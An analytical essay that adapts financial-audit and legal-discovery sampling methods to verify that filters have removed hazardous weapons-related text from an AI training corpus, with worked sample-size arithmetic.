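| 20% | 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 33% |
| 98% | 5.1% | 71% |

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers whose filters are about as good as the one in the invented example, 98 are over the limit and two are within it. The audits wrongly pass about five of the 98 and correctly pass the two that are within the limit. Five of the seven clean opinions are therefore wrong, even though every audit met its 5% target. For only one clean opinion in twenty to be wrong, the auditors would need a detection risk of about 0.1%.

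Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, accepted much of this criticism and added that audits sometimes raise false alarms. If the auditor wrongly failed one of the two good corpora, five of the remaining six clean opinions would be wrong. But he also defended the simple formula, arguing that an auditor who strongly expects a material error would probably estimate its size so that the client could correct it, rather than run a pass-or-fail test. That seems right for a corpus. A developer whose filter has 98% recall on a million hazardous documents should improve the filter before anyone pays for a search to support a clean opinion.

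*Audit Risk Modelling* (Woodhead, 1992) reports that auditors in the United States and Britain used the product of the component risks for planning, while a Canadian approach calculated the risk that remained after the evidence had been collected. An auditor of a corpus could sensibly do both, using the product to decide how much to read and the Canadian calculation to decide whether to approve the corpus.

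Both calculations treat "too much" as a single amount. Leslie pointed out that errors come in every size, and that the risk after a clean result can approach 50% if the error is about equally likely to lie just above or just below the limit. Kinney doubted that this would change sample sizes much in financial audits, but it could matter a lot for a corpus. A random sample of 150,000 documents has about a 5% chance of containing none of 20,000 survivors, but about an 85% chance of containing none of 1,100. An auditor who states a detection risk should also state the number of survivors it applies to.

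### Where the probabilities come from

The inputs to the formula are mostly matters of judgment. The AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide from the American accountants' professional body, suggests overlapping ranges for control-failure risk: 10–30% when auditors can rely substantially on the controls, 20–70% when they can rely on them moderately, and 60–100% when they can rely on them little or not at all. With inherent risk at 100% and a 5% target, an auditor who chose "moderate" could justify a detection risk from 7% to 25%. The ICAEW's *Risk assessment challenges* accepts that outcomes will vary because risk assessment depends on judgment.

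Variation between auditors is tolerable when they have seen many similar companies and learned how often controls fail, but nobody has comparable experience with weapons filters. A company that pays for its own audit would also have a reason to prefer an auditor who chose 20%.

Kinney thought that auditors should not assess inherent risk and control risk separately. He compared auditors who do this to a security worker at Kansas City's airport who has to estimate how many passengers would carry guns if there were no checks. The worker has no idea, having never seen the airport without checks, but might have a better idea of how often a gun gets onto a plane, which depends on both the passengers and the checks.

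A corpus is easier in one respect, because an auditor can examine the unfiltered text if the developer kept a copy. Experts could read a sample to estimate how many hazardous documents there were, then run the filter on the ones they found. But the auditor still needs to assess the combined risk, which is the chance that more than 1,000 hazardous documents got through. Assessing it directly would avoid multiplying two numbers that depend on each other and remove the temptation to enter a miss rate as control risk.

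### European rules without the formula

EU law already applies these risk categories to technology companies. The European Commission's regulation on platform audits requires auditors to analyse inherent, control and detection risks for each of a company's obligations before testing, and to update the analysis as they learn more. The Commission expects online marketplaces to have different inherent risks from search engines or video platforms, much as scientific papers in a training corpus have different inherent risks from code. If the company has its own analysis of inherent and control risks, it must give it to the auditors. An AI developer could likewise give auditors its estimates of how much hazardous text each source contained.

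The regulation mentions language models. To audit whether a platform has reduced the risks of a chatbot, for example, the auditor should first assess the company's controls and then choose tests according to how robust those controls are. This follows the logic of the audit risk model, but the regulation contains no formula and no 5% target. Even when controls are strong, the auditor must do at least some direct analysis of whether the company complied with each obligation.

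The three risks, as the Commission defines them, could not simply be multiplied, because they concern different events. Inherent risk is the risk of breaking the rules, while control risk and detection risk are risks of failing to catch a misstatement, and a breach of the rules need not involve a misstatement. Anyone who adapted the regulation for training data would need to define all three in terms of the same event, such as more than 1,000 hazardous documents remaining after filtering.

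If the risk stays too high for auditors to reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, the regulation requires them to explain why in their report. For a corpus with a weak filter and a search that may miss the same text as the filter, that explanation could be more informative than a calculated audit risk of 5%.

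## Tests of controls: checking that the filter works

An auditor who wants to set control risk below 100% needs evidence about the filter. The PCAOB's *AS 2301*, a standard on how auditors should respond to risk, distinguishes a control's design effectiveness from its operating effectiveness. Design effectiveness is whether the control would prevent or detect material errors if competent people operated it as prescribed. Operating effectiveness is whether competent people did operate it that way.

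A filter can have either property without the other. In the invented corpus, a filter with 98% recall could process all billion documents as intended and still leave 20,000 hazardous ones, so its design is inadequate for a limit of 1,000. A filter with 99.99% recall is well designed, but it can't remove hazardous documents from a batch that never goes through it. The auditor should report which problem it found, because the developer would fix the first by building a better filter and the second by keeping better track of its data.

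The PCAOB doesn't let auditors infer that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts, since there may have been no errors for the control to catch. O'Brien and colleagues used low scores from a filtered model to argue that their filter had caught enough. By the same reasoning, those scores would not count as a test of the filter.

### Following one source through the pipeline

Auditors usually evaluate a control's design by doing a walkthrough, in which they follow a transaction through the company's systems, question staff and inspect documents. An auditor of a corpus could pick one source, such as a collection of scientific papers, and follow it from download to the files the model trains on.

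At each step the auditor asks what could go wrong. Software that extracts text from scanned pages might garble technical terms so that they match no keyword. A program might split long documents into pieces before filtering. The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues built passes any document with fewer than two listed terms, so if a document contains two listed terms and the split falls between them, both halves would pass.

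A walkthrough can also expose limits in the basic approach. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a token-level classifier found some medical text in about 77% of documents, while a document-level classifier labelled only 18% as medical. Filtering whole documents would therefore either leave a lot of medical text behind or remove many mostly harmless documents. Weapons-relevant text is much rarer than medical text, but a dangerous paragraph in a long, otherwise harmless document poses the same problem.

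To find documents that skipped the filter, an auditor has to start with the files the model trained on and trace them back to the filter's log. The PCAOB warns in its sampling standard that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and the log records only documents that went through the filter.

Testing the filter requires access to the developer's systems. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) concludes that no one can verify an entire data-processing pipeline from disclosures, although a model's behaviour might reveal significant omissions.

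### Reruns, records and late additions

The PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. Asking staff produces the least and is never enough on its own. Watching them work produces more, inspecting documents more still, and independently performing the control again the most.

Repeating a filter's work takes little compute. The auditor could take 10,000 unfiltered documents, run the declared version of the filter on a separate computer, and compare each decision with the developer's log. If the rerun removes a document that the log lists as kept, the developer may have used a different threshold or keyword list. The European Commission similarly expects auditors of online platforms to test algorithms, for example by independently reproducing a company's accuracy figures. It also bars the company from interfering with the choice of sample.

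A rerun repeats the filter's mistakes, so it is evidence that the filter ran as specified but not of its recall, the share of hazardous text it caught. It also covers only the documents in the sample. For the rest, the auditor relies partly on records of which version ran when, who could change it and who approved each change. These records need to cover the program, the keyword list, the classifier and the threshold. *AS 2301* requires evidence for the whole period over which the auditor relies on a control, and new evidence after any significant change. If the developer raised the threshold from 0.01 to 0.5 halfway through that period, tests of the earlier version would provide little evidence about the later one.

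An auditor should check exceptions especially carefully, because a developer may exempt a source that it trusts or add text after the main filtering run. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar, openly and for a good reason, when they filtered the annealing text with both stages. They replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same. The auditor should list everything that entered the training files late and find out which filter, if any, processed it.

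### Planting marked documents

An auditor can also insert harmless documents with a unique marker at the start of the pipeline and later search the training files for the marker. The documents must trigger the filter, so they might be nonsense articles full of blocklist terms. Before inserting them, the auditor runs the declared filter on them separately to confirm that it removes every one. If one turns up in the training files, the filter didn't run properly on that batch.

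Because the auditor chose documents that the filter is known to catch, this test also checks whether the filter is operating, not its recall. The auditor should plant the documents in several sources, including late additions, without telling anyone who runs the filter. A developer that knew the marker could search for it and delete the documents. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 13*, an earlier version of *AS 2301*, recommends some unpredictability for similar reasons and gives unannounced procedures as an example.

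AI researchers already use such markers, called canary strings. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) defines one as a unique sequence of characters placed in a document or dataset to test whether a model was trained on it. Creators of AI benchmarks include canary strings partly so that developers can find the test questions and remove them from training data. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce one of these strings.

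That probably isn't a failed control in Google's case, though it looks like one. According to the post, Google chooses not to filter on canary strings and removes benchmark questions by other methods. The string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation, which contain no test questions. An auditor needs to know what the filter was supposed to remove before calling a surviving marker a failure.

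### From the filtered files to the trained model

Even perfect filtering does not help if the developer trained the model on a different set of files. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a method for verifying training, notes that markers can show that a developer trained a model on certain data but not that it followed the training process it declared. Cryptographic proofs could show that it did, but they still take a lot of computation and are difficult to use on large models.

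*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a less demanding method. At each training step, software records a fingerprint of the model's parameters and of the data used. Each record incorporates the previous one, so nobody can alter an earlier one unnoticed, and the software reruns randomly selected steps to check that they match the records. A verifier can then check whether a particular document was in the training data. With this method, training took at most 1.19 times as long for a model with 2 billion parameters, the largest tested.

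An auditor could use such a record to check that the documents the filter removed stayed out. The check requires access to both the training data and the model, and it assumes the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on its own computers. It works only for documents the auditor can name, so it can't find hazardous text that nobody has identified.

### How many failures to tolerate

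Auditors call each failure of a control to operate as prescribed a deviation. Before testing a sample, they set a tolerable deviation rate, the highest rate at which they would still rely on the control as planned. The PCAOB suggests that 5% or less might be reasonable for an auditor who relies heavily on the control, and 10% or more for one who relies on it less.

Suppose 5% of documents skipped the filter. The chance that 59 randomly chosen documents would all have gone through it is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. An auditor who traces 59 documents and finds no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. With 58 documents, the chance is 5.1%, slightly too high for 95% confidence. The table gives the sample sizes for other rates.

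| Failure rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Sample needed with no failures | Sample needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who finds two or more deviations in a sample of 60 items may conclude that the risk is too high. An item the auditor can't test, perhaps because the log is missing, ordinarily counts as a deviation.

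A 5% deviation rate is tolerable in accounting partly because many deviations do no harm. A payment that lacks a manager's signature may still be proper. Most documents that skip a filter are harmless too, but 5% of the invented corpus is 50 million documents, and about 50,000 of those would be hazardous. Even a 0.1% rate would let in about 1,000 hazardous documents, which would use up the whole limit and leave no room for those the filter checks but misses.

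A program can check every document in the training files against the filter's log, because matching identifiers takes no judgment about what is hazardous. The auditor therefore doesn't need to sample for this test. Sampling is more useful for work that people do by hand, such as reviewing documents that the classifier scored close to its threshold.

### Why an automated control may need few tests

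A program that calculates interest does so the same way every time. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, on audits of companies' internal controls, therefore allows a strategy called benchmarking. The auditor tests an automated control once. In later years, the auditor can skip that test after verifying that the program has not changed and that the company still controls who can change it. The auditor also has to consider any tables the program uses, such as a list of interest rates.

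A filter relies on its keyword list much as an interest calculation relies on a table of rates. An auditor could record a digital fingerprint of the program, keywords, classifier and threshold, and later check that they still matched it. With good controls over changes, a few tests could then support the claim that the same filter processed a billion documents.

They would not show that the filter made the right decisions. *AS 2201* gives the example of a control whose designers assumed that a file would contain only positive amounts. The control stops working once negative amounts appear, even though the program hasn't changed. Nobody can list the kinds of text that might turn up on the web the way an accountant can list the kinds of number that might turn up in a file. An unchanged classifier that worked well on last year's crawl could miss this year's slang or machine-written paraphrases.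 The auditor can carry forward evidence about the filter's operation, but should test recall again whenever the developer adds a new kind of text.

### What the published recall figures measured

O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist on two sets of labelled documents. The smaller set contained scientific papers and a language model's rewrites of papers as articles, exams or lecture transcripts. The larger set added web documents that a language model had labelled.

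| | Papers and rewrites | With web documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy documents | 9,782 | 10,809 |
| Other documents | 12,884 | 19,521 |
| Recall | 98.02% | 98.21% |
| Precision | 58.28% | 44.02% |

The web documents cannot be used to measure what the blocklist misses, because the researchers took them from documents it had already flagged. The blocklist missed about 194 of the 9,782 proxy documents in the smaller set, a recall of about 98.0%. Adding the web documents raised the total to 10,809 without adding any misses, which is the only reason recall rose to 98.21%.

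Precision fell for a related reason, since the blocklist had also flagged all the harmless web documents. These documents were suitable for training the classifier, which only processes flagged text. Neither precision figure describes the real corpus, because the blocklist flagged more than half of the harmless documents in the smaller set, many of them biology papers, but only 8.42% of all pretraining documents.

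The 98% figure is therefore good evidence about research papers but weak evidence about anything else. The researchers took their keywords from the same collection of papers, and a rewritten paper probably keeps many of its technical terms. The researchers also warn that relevant knowledge could appear in many other forms, and that a classifier trained on such papers may perform poorly on unfamiliar text.

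The figure also covers only the blocklist. The PCAOB tells auditors to treat controls as a single procedure when they work only in combination. This applies to a two-stage filter that removes a document only if both stages flag it. If each stage caught 98% of the hazardous documents it received, the two together would catch about 96%. An auditor should therefore test the filter from end to end.

### Testing recall with known documents

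The developer of the invented corpus needs a recall of 99.9%, or a miss rate of 0.1%. By the same arithmetic as before, the auditor can support this by running the filter on about 3,000 known hazardous documents and finding that it misses none. To support the same limit by reading random documents from the filtered corpus, the auditor would have to read about 3 million and find nothing hazardous, so the recall test appears to take about a thousandth of the work.

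The test is hard to pass. The invented filter, with a recall of 98%, would miss about 60 of the 3,000 documents. A filter with a recall of exactly 99.9% would pass only one time in twenty, and even one with 99.99% would fail about a quarter of the time. The developer could ask for a larger test that allows one miss, but would still need a filter considerably better than the limit requires.

The documents also have to be independent. If the filter recognises a paper by the name of a virus, it will probably recognise three rewrites of that paper too. A set of 750 papers with three rewrites each contains 3,000 documents but may provide little more evidence than the 750 originals, which would support a recall of only 99.6%. Collecting thousands of hazardous documents is itself a security risk. Proxy papers are safer to handle, but the filter's recall on them may differ from its recall on hazardous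 documents.

### Two conditions for relying on the result

A recall test supports a limit on surviving text only if the test documents represent the hazardous text in the corpus. Consider another hypothetical filter, which catches 99.99% of hazardous documents written like research papers and 80% of all others. If 900,000 of the million hazardous documents are written like papers, the filter misses 90 of those and 20,000 of the rest. Yet if the test used 3,000 paper-style documents, the filter would have about a 74% chance of catching them all.

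An experiment at Anthropic shows this problem in practice. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they compared classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by a language model. The best classifier, a large model following written instructions, had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96. But when they added it as another step in the real filter, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on questions about weapons, not lower. They suspect this happened because the real pretraining documents differed from the artificial ones. They also read samples of the text their classifiers had flagged and found it correctly flagged, but this checked only precision and could not reveal what the classifiers had missed.

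Using a classifier to find test documents creates a similar problem. *DETER* (2026), an experiment on suppressing medical knowledge during training, used one classifier both to select the training data and to define some of the test data. The paper lists shared blind spots among its limitations.

The other condition is an upper bound on the amount of hazardous text before filtering, because a filter with the same recall leaves more behind when the corpus had more to begin with. Suppose experts read 100,000 random documents from an unfiltered copy of the invented corpus and find 100 hazardous ones.

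The auditor's best estimate is a million hazardous documents, with 97.5% confidence that there are no more than about 1.22 million. To leave at most 1,000 of those, the filter has to miss fewer than 0.082%. To show that it does, also with 97.5% confidence, the auditor has to run about 4,500 known hazardous documents through the filter and find no misses. The two risks of error add up to at most 5%, so the auditor can then be 95% confident that the corpus is within the limit.

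But 4,500 representative hazardous documents would be hard to find. If one document in every thousand is hazardous, finding even 3,000 by random reading would mean reading about 3 million unfiltered documents, which is as much work as the random search that the recall test was supposed to avoid. The test saves work only if the auditor has an easier source of hazardous documents, such as published papers or examples written by experts, but these are the most likely to differ from those in the corpus.

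A reasonable compromise is to use both kinds. The 100 hazardous documents from the random sample are representative, but even if the filter caught all of them, the result would support a recall of only about 97%. The auditor can still use them to check the larger set. If the filter catches all 4,500 of the easily obtained documents but misses three of the 100, the larger set is probably unrepresentative and the auditor should not rely on it.

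### Why auditors still have to examine the accounts

*AS 2301* requires auditors to perform substantive procedures on every significant account, no matter how low they assess control risk. For significant risks, which include fraud, they must also examine individual items. The PCAOB requires this because all internal controls have limits. People make mistakes and misjudgments, they can collude, and managers can override the controls.

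One could argue that this rule doesn't suit a filter, because software doesn't get tired or collude, and because reading a modest sample can't confirm a limit of 1,000 documents.

The rule should still carry over, because reading the surviving text checks the assumption behind the recall test. If 20,000 hazardous documents remain, a random sample of 100,000 has about an 86% chance of containing at least one, and that document would show the auditor what kind of text the filter misses. The auditor can improve the odds by reading more from the riskiest sources. In the invented corpus, 5,400 hazardous documents remain among 25 million machine-generated ones, so a sample of 100,000 from that source alone should contain about 22 of them.

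The PCAOB also requires auditors to test controls when substantive procedures alone can't provide enough evidence, which may happen when records exist only in electronic form. This seems to be true of a training corpus, since few auditors could read 3 million documents. Auditing a corpus would therefore require both kinds of test, as the European Commission already requires for online platforms.

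The PCAOB allows "dual-purpose" tests, in which the auditor uses the same item to test a control and to look for errors. For each document drawn from the training files, the auditor could check the log to confirm that the filter processed it, and an expert could then read it for hazardous content. The auditor would have to evaluate the two results separately, because a document can go through the filter as prescribed and still be hazardous.

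## Substantive testing: searching the corpus for surviving text

The most direct test of a claim that no more than 1,000 hazardous documents remain is to have experts read a random sample of documents from the training files. This works whatever kind of text the filter misses, but it takes an enormous amount of reading.

### How many documents to read

Suppose a share *p* of the filtered corpus is hazardous. A random document is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* random documents are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is the chance that the auditor finds nothing although hazardous text remains. Setting it equal to the detection risk that the auditor will accept, and solving for *n*, gives this approximation for small values of *p*:

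*n* ≈ −ln(detection risk) ÷ *p*

The provisional limit of 1,000 documents in a billion is a rate of one in a million. For a detection risk of 5%, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the auditor has to read about 3 million documents and find nothing hazardous. At two minutes each, that is 100,000 hours, or a year's work for about 50 people. If good evidence about the filter lets the auditor accept a detection risk of 25%, the sample is still about 1.4 million documents.

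| Surviving documents to rule out | Sample at 5% detection risk | Hours at 5% | Sample at 25% detection risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 million | 100,000 | 1.4 million |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 | 139,000 |
| 20,000 | 150,000 | 5,000 | 69,000 |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 | 14,000 |

Accountants use the same arithmetic. The AICPA's *Proposed audit guide* (1982), a draft of its sampling guide, lists "reliability factors" of 1, 2 and 3 for risks of 37%, 14% and 5%. These factors are rounded values of −ln(risk). An auditor who can tolerate an error of $15,000 in a $500,000 account, or 3%, needs to sample about 100 items. The corpus auditor needs 30,000 times as many because the tolerable rate is 30,000 times lower.

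According to the PCAOB, the number of items in an account has virtually no effect on the sample size unless the account is very small. This holds when the limit on surviving text is a percentage of the corpus. When the limit is a fixed count, doubling the corpus halves the tolerable rate and doubles the required sample, so a corpus of 10 billion documents would need a sample of 30 million.

The test also often fails developers who are within the limit. If only 500 hazardous documents remain, half the limit, a sample of 3 million contains 1.5 of them on average, and the developer fails 78% of the time. The auditor could instead read 7.75 million documents and allow three hits, which gives the same 5% risk by the AICPA's factors. The same developer would still pass only about 46% of the time.

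In *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, Dimm makes this complaint about a similar test in legal work. In his example, lawyers want to show that a search found at least 70% of the relevant documents, but the search is more likely to fail than pass unless it found over 94%. The lawyers also can't keep drawing new samples until one passes, because each attempt adds another chance of passing an inadequate search. Dimm proposes testing in stages, with the pass and fail marks for every stage fixed in advance. Clear passes and failures end early, and only borderline cases require more reading. An auditor of a corpus could use the same design, although even its early stages would involve a very large number of documents.

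### When the readers make mistakes

The arithmetic so far assumes that readers make no mistakes. Suppose they wrongly mark one harmless document in 1,000 as hazardous. A sample of 3 million then produces about 3,000 false alarms. If the corpus is exactly at its limit, the sample also contains about three truly hazardous documents. Projecting these results to the whole corpus without correcting for the false alarms gives an estimate of about a million hazardous documents, as many as there were before any filtering.

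A second expert could recheck 3,000 flagged documents in about 100 hours, so false alarms are manageable. Missed documents are a worse problem because nobody rechecks the millions that the first reader cleared. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) examined a review of opioid litigation documents in which junior lawyers rejected 34% of those that a subject expert considered relevant. If readers missed the same share of hazardous documents, the auditor would need to sample about 4.5 million documents instead of 3 million, and would have to know the miss rate to correct for it.

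Readers who know that the documents have already passed a filter may also expect them all to be harmless. Dimm warns that marking one borderline document harmless can turn a failure into a pass. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, compare reviewers who can guess how others coded a document to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answers. The auditor could reduce this bias by mixing in documents that the filter removed, without telling the readers which they are. If experts have already confirmed that some of these are hazardous, the share of those that the readers miss also gives a rough estimate of their overall miss rate.

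### How lawyers check discarded documents

In US lawsuits, each side has to search its own files for relevant documents and give them to the other side. A company with hundreds of thousands of emails may use keywords or a classifier to discard most of them, then have lawyers read a random sample of the discarded ones. Lawyers call this an elusion test because it estimates how many relevant documents eluded the search. The filtered corpus corresponds to the discard pile, since it contains everything the filter did not flag as hazardous.

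In the patent case Deal Genius v. O2COOL, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents from a discard pile of 590,706 and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. The pile later grew to 662,502 documents. Favro, an outside expert whom the court had appointed as special master to settle the parties' disputes, projected in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023) that it contained about 530 relevant documents. Deal Genius's latest production had contained only 54 documents, so even this low rate implied that the searches had missed far more relevant documents than that production included.

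O2COOL then asked for another search of the discard pile, using two people's names. It found 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro thought this raised questions about the test's reliability, and he ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search. He was right to order more searching, but the sample was not faulty. It covered only 0.4% of the pile, so it had about an 89% chance of containing none of the 28. A random sample can estimate a total, but it is a poor way to find a small group of important documents.

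Favro says lawyers may agree to stop searching if the rate falls below a benchmark such as 2%, though he suggests searching further when relevant documents are rare to begin with. A developer with no filter would meet that benchmark in the invented corpus.

The usual sample is also far too small. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the profession's "odd fixation on the number 2399", the sample size that gives a margin of error of two percentage points with 95% confidence. A sample of that size from the filtered corpus would have about a 95% chance of containing none of the 20,000 survivors. Grossman and Cormack think such samples can reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success, though for a corpus, samples of this size would miss even a major failure.

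ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from an association of legal-discovery specialists, warns that sampling only the documents a search did not select can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents the search selected. For a corpus, this means reading some of what the filter removed as well as some of what it kept. Suppose the filter removed 10 million documents and a sample shows that only 1% of them were hazardous. It then caught about 100,000 hazardous documents, and if 20,000 others survived, its recall was about 83%. Had it caught a million, the same 20,000 survivors would put recall at about 98%.

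### Reading the riskiest documents first

Financial auditors rarely rely on random samples alone. The PCAOB tells them to individually examine items where sampling risk is not acceptable, such as those large enough to contain a material error by themselves. The AICPA's draft describes a company that bought $2 million of equipment and buildings, with $1.6 million spent on five large purchases and $400,000 on 400 smaller ones. The auditor examines all five large purchases, then decides whether to sample the rest. That decision depends on how much error the remaining $400,000 could contain, not on having already checked 80% of the money.

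An auditor could use a classifier to rank the documents by how hazardous they appear and have experts read the top million. Suppose this takes 33,000 hours and finds 15,000 of the 20,000 surviving hazardous documents, which the developer deletes. The remaining 5,000 are still five times the limit. The auditor can't tell this from the search, because it could have found the same 15,000 whether 50 or 50,000 remained among the other 999 million documents.

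In the accounting example, the remaining purchases cannot be overstated by more than their recorded $400,000, but low-scoring documents have no such limit. The auditor would still need to read a random sample of about 2,997,000 documents to show that no more than 1,000 of the other 999 million are hazardous. Reading the riskiest million documents would therefore reduce the random sample by only about 3,000.

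The PCAOB's recent rules on data analysis address the same gap. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), an auditor who selects specific items to test must consider whether the remaining items have a reasonable possibility of containing a material misstatement. If they do, the auditor must test for it. The rules apply to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so most companies' 2026 accounts will be the first covered.

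### Dividing the corpus into groups

Most of the effort in reviewing a random sample goes to documents that are almost certainly harmless. The PCAOB suggests that auditors can often reduce the sample size by dividing the items into similar groups and sampling each group separately, a method called stratification.

The invented corpus has five sources of text, with different rates of hazardous documents. If the auditor knew those rates and divided the reading among the sources as efficiently as possible, an equally precise estimate of the total would take about 27% less reading. The reduction is modest because the web crawl contains 90% of the documents and nearly half of the surviving hazardous ones.

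Grouping documents by classifier score could save much more reading. Suppose the million highest-scoring documents contain 15,000 survivors, the next 99 million contain 4,000, and the remaining 900 million contain 1,000. Dividing the reading efficiently among these groups would cut the work by about 86%.

These savings assume that the auditor already knows roughly where the hazardous text is. An auditor who wants an equal chance of finding it in any group has to sample every group at the same rate. Halving the rate in the web crawl, for example, raises the chance of missing all of 1,000 hazardous documents there from 5% to 22%.

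An auditor can read far fewer documents by assuming where the surviving hazardous text is concentrated. Suppose a classifier picks out the 10 million most suspicious documents, and the auditor assumes that this group contains at least half of the surviving hazardous text. If 1,000 hazardous documents remain in the corpus, at least 500 are in the group, or one in 20,000. Reading 60,000 random documents from the group is enough for a 5% detection risk, and takes 2,000 hours instead of 100,000. But if the group contains only 1% of the surviving text, the same test has a 94% chance of finding nothing.

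The assumption lets the auditor skip 98% of the reading, and the smaller sample does not test it. An auditor who takes this shortcut should justify the assumption and state how large the detection risk would be if it were wrong.

### Sampling in proportion to risk

Accountants often use monetary unit sampling, which the AICPA's draft calls probability-proportional-to-size sampling. Every dollar in an account has the same chance of selection, and selecting a dollar selects the whole invoice containing it. For a 5% risk of missing a $15,000 error, the auditor divides $15,000 by 3, the factor for that risk, and selects every 5,000th dollar. An invoice for $5,000 or more is certain to be selected, while one for $2,500 has a 50% chance.

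A corpus auditor could base each document's chance of selection on its classifier score instead of a dollar amount. A suspicious document might have a 1 in 100 chance of selection, and an apparently harmless one a 1 in 100,000 chance. The auditor then has to weight each hazardous document found by the inverse of its chance of selection, so one from the suspicious group represents about 100 documents and one from the other group about 100,000.

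Finding a single hazardous document in the low-scoring group would therefore produce an estimate a hundred times the limit. Finding none would still give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 300,000 hazardous documents, so the auditor has to trust the scores to conclude that the low-scoring documents contribute little to the total.

The method works better for money because a large invoice can contain a larger overstatement than a small one, so large invoices deserve more scrutiny. But every hazardous document counts as one document, whatever its score. The AICPA's draft also notes that the method is designed mainly for overstatements. A debt of $100,000 that the company has recorded as $100 has very little chance of selection, as does a hazardous document with a low score.

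The classifier's scores could put an upper limit on the number of hazardous documents only if very small probabilities were accurate, and checking that would require reading millions of documents. For example, if the classifier correctly gave each of 999 million documents a one in a million chance of being hazardous, the expected total would be about 999.

### Estimating what two searches missed

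An auditor could estimate how many hazardous documents a corpus contains by searching it with two detectors. The estimate is the number the first detector finds, multiplied by the number the second finds, divided by the number both find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

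Suppose one detector finds 6,000 hazardous documents in the filtered corpus and another finds 5,000, with 1,500 in common, after experts discard the false alarms. The estimated total is 6,000 × 5,000 ÷ 1,500, or 20,000. Together the detectors have found 9,500 documents, so about 10,500 remain undetected. The auditor gets this estimate without finding most of the hazardous text or reading millions of random documents.

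The calculation assumes that finding a document with one detector makes it no more likely that the other will find it. Detectors with shared blind spots violate this assumption because they tend to find the same easy documents. If the overlap were 4,000 instead of 1,500, the estimated total would be 7,500. The auditor would think that about 500 hazardous documents remained unfound when the real number was 13,000.

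Using several detectors helps somewhat, because the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many documents they all missed. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies this kind of method to deciding when people can stop reviewing documents. In its simplest form, Chao's estimator squares the number of documents found by exactly one detector and divides by twice the number found by exactly two. If exactly one detector found 3,000 documents and exactly two found another 1,000, the estimated number missed is 4,500.

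When some documents are much harder to find than others, Chao's estimate tends to be too low, so people usually treat it as a minimum. A minimum can show that a corpus is over the limit, but not that it is under the limit, which is what a developer would want from the audit. Using very different detectors, such as a keyword search, a language model and people who know the relevant slang, would make the estimate more credible, but it would still be a minimum.

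### Scanning every document

The auditor can run its own classifier on all of the nearly one billion documents, which removes sampling risk. Nonsampling risk remains, because the classifier may fail to recognise a hazardous document. The PCAOB's amended paragraph on nonsampling risk takes effect on December 15, 2026.

The PCAOB's 2024 rules recognise that auditors now analyse whole populations of transactions. During the consultation, several commenters asked whether an auditor who scanned everything and found nothing to investigate would have enough evidence. The PCAOB declined to say, because the answer depends on the circumstances. It gave the example of an auditor who uses a company's own data to match every invoice to a shipment. Even if every invoice matches, the auditor may also need to examine a sample of customers' orders and payments, because that information comes from outside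 the company. The rules do not specifically address auditors' use of artificial intelligence.

By the same logic, a clean scan of a corpus would not necessarily be enough evidence. A scan with the developer's own classifier would be especially weak, like matching a company's invoices to its own shipping records.

The false-alarm rate determines how many hours experts spend reviewing a scan's results. If the auditor's classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless documents, experts have to read about a million of them, which takes 33,000 hours. At 0.01%, this falls to 3,300 hours, far less than a random sample of 3 million documents would take. The review also finds hazardous documents for the developer to delete, whereas a random sample would find very few.

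It is difficult to estimate how many hazardous documents the scan misses. In an example from Grossman and Cormack, keywords with 70% recall, then a classifier with 80%, then human reviewers with 75% find only 42% of the relevant documents. If a scan with that recall found 420 hazardous documents, the estimated total would be about 1,000, right at the limit.

But if the scan shared the filter's blind spots and its real recall on the surviving documents was 4%, the same 420 would imply that more than 10,000 had survived. Measuring the scan's recall, like measuring the filter's, would require a representative set of documents found by reading a random sample.

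### Language models as readers

At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, a language model could read the whole invented corpus for $1 million. Human experts paid $50 an hour would cost $5 million to read the random sample alone. If language models could read reliably enough, the size of the corpus would no longer be the main obstacle.

Evidence from legal work is encouraging but limited. Cormack and Grossman examined an opioid review of 45,004 documents that compared Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, with an older machine-learning tool backed by junior lawyers. The subject expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. The generative tool caught 87.7% of these, while the older process caught 64.4%. With only 73 relevant documents, the generative tool's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 94%.

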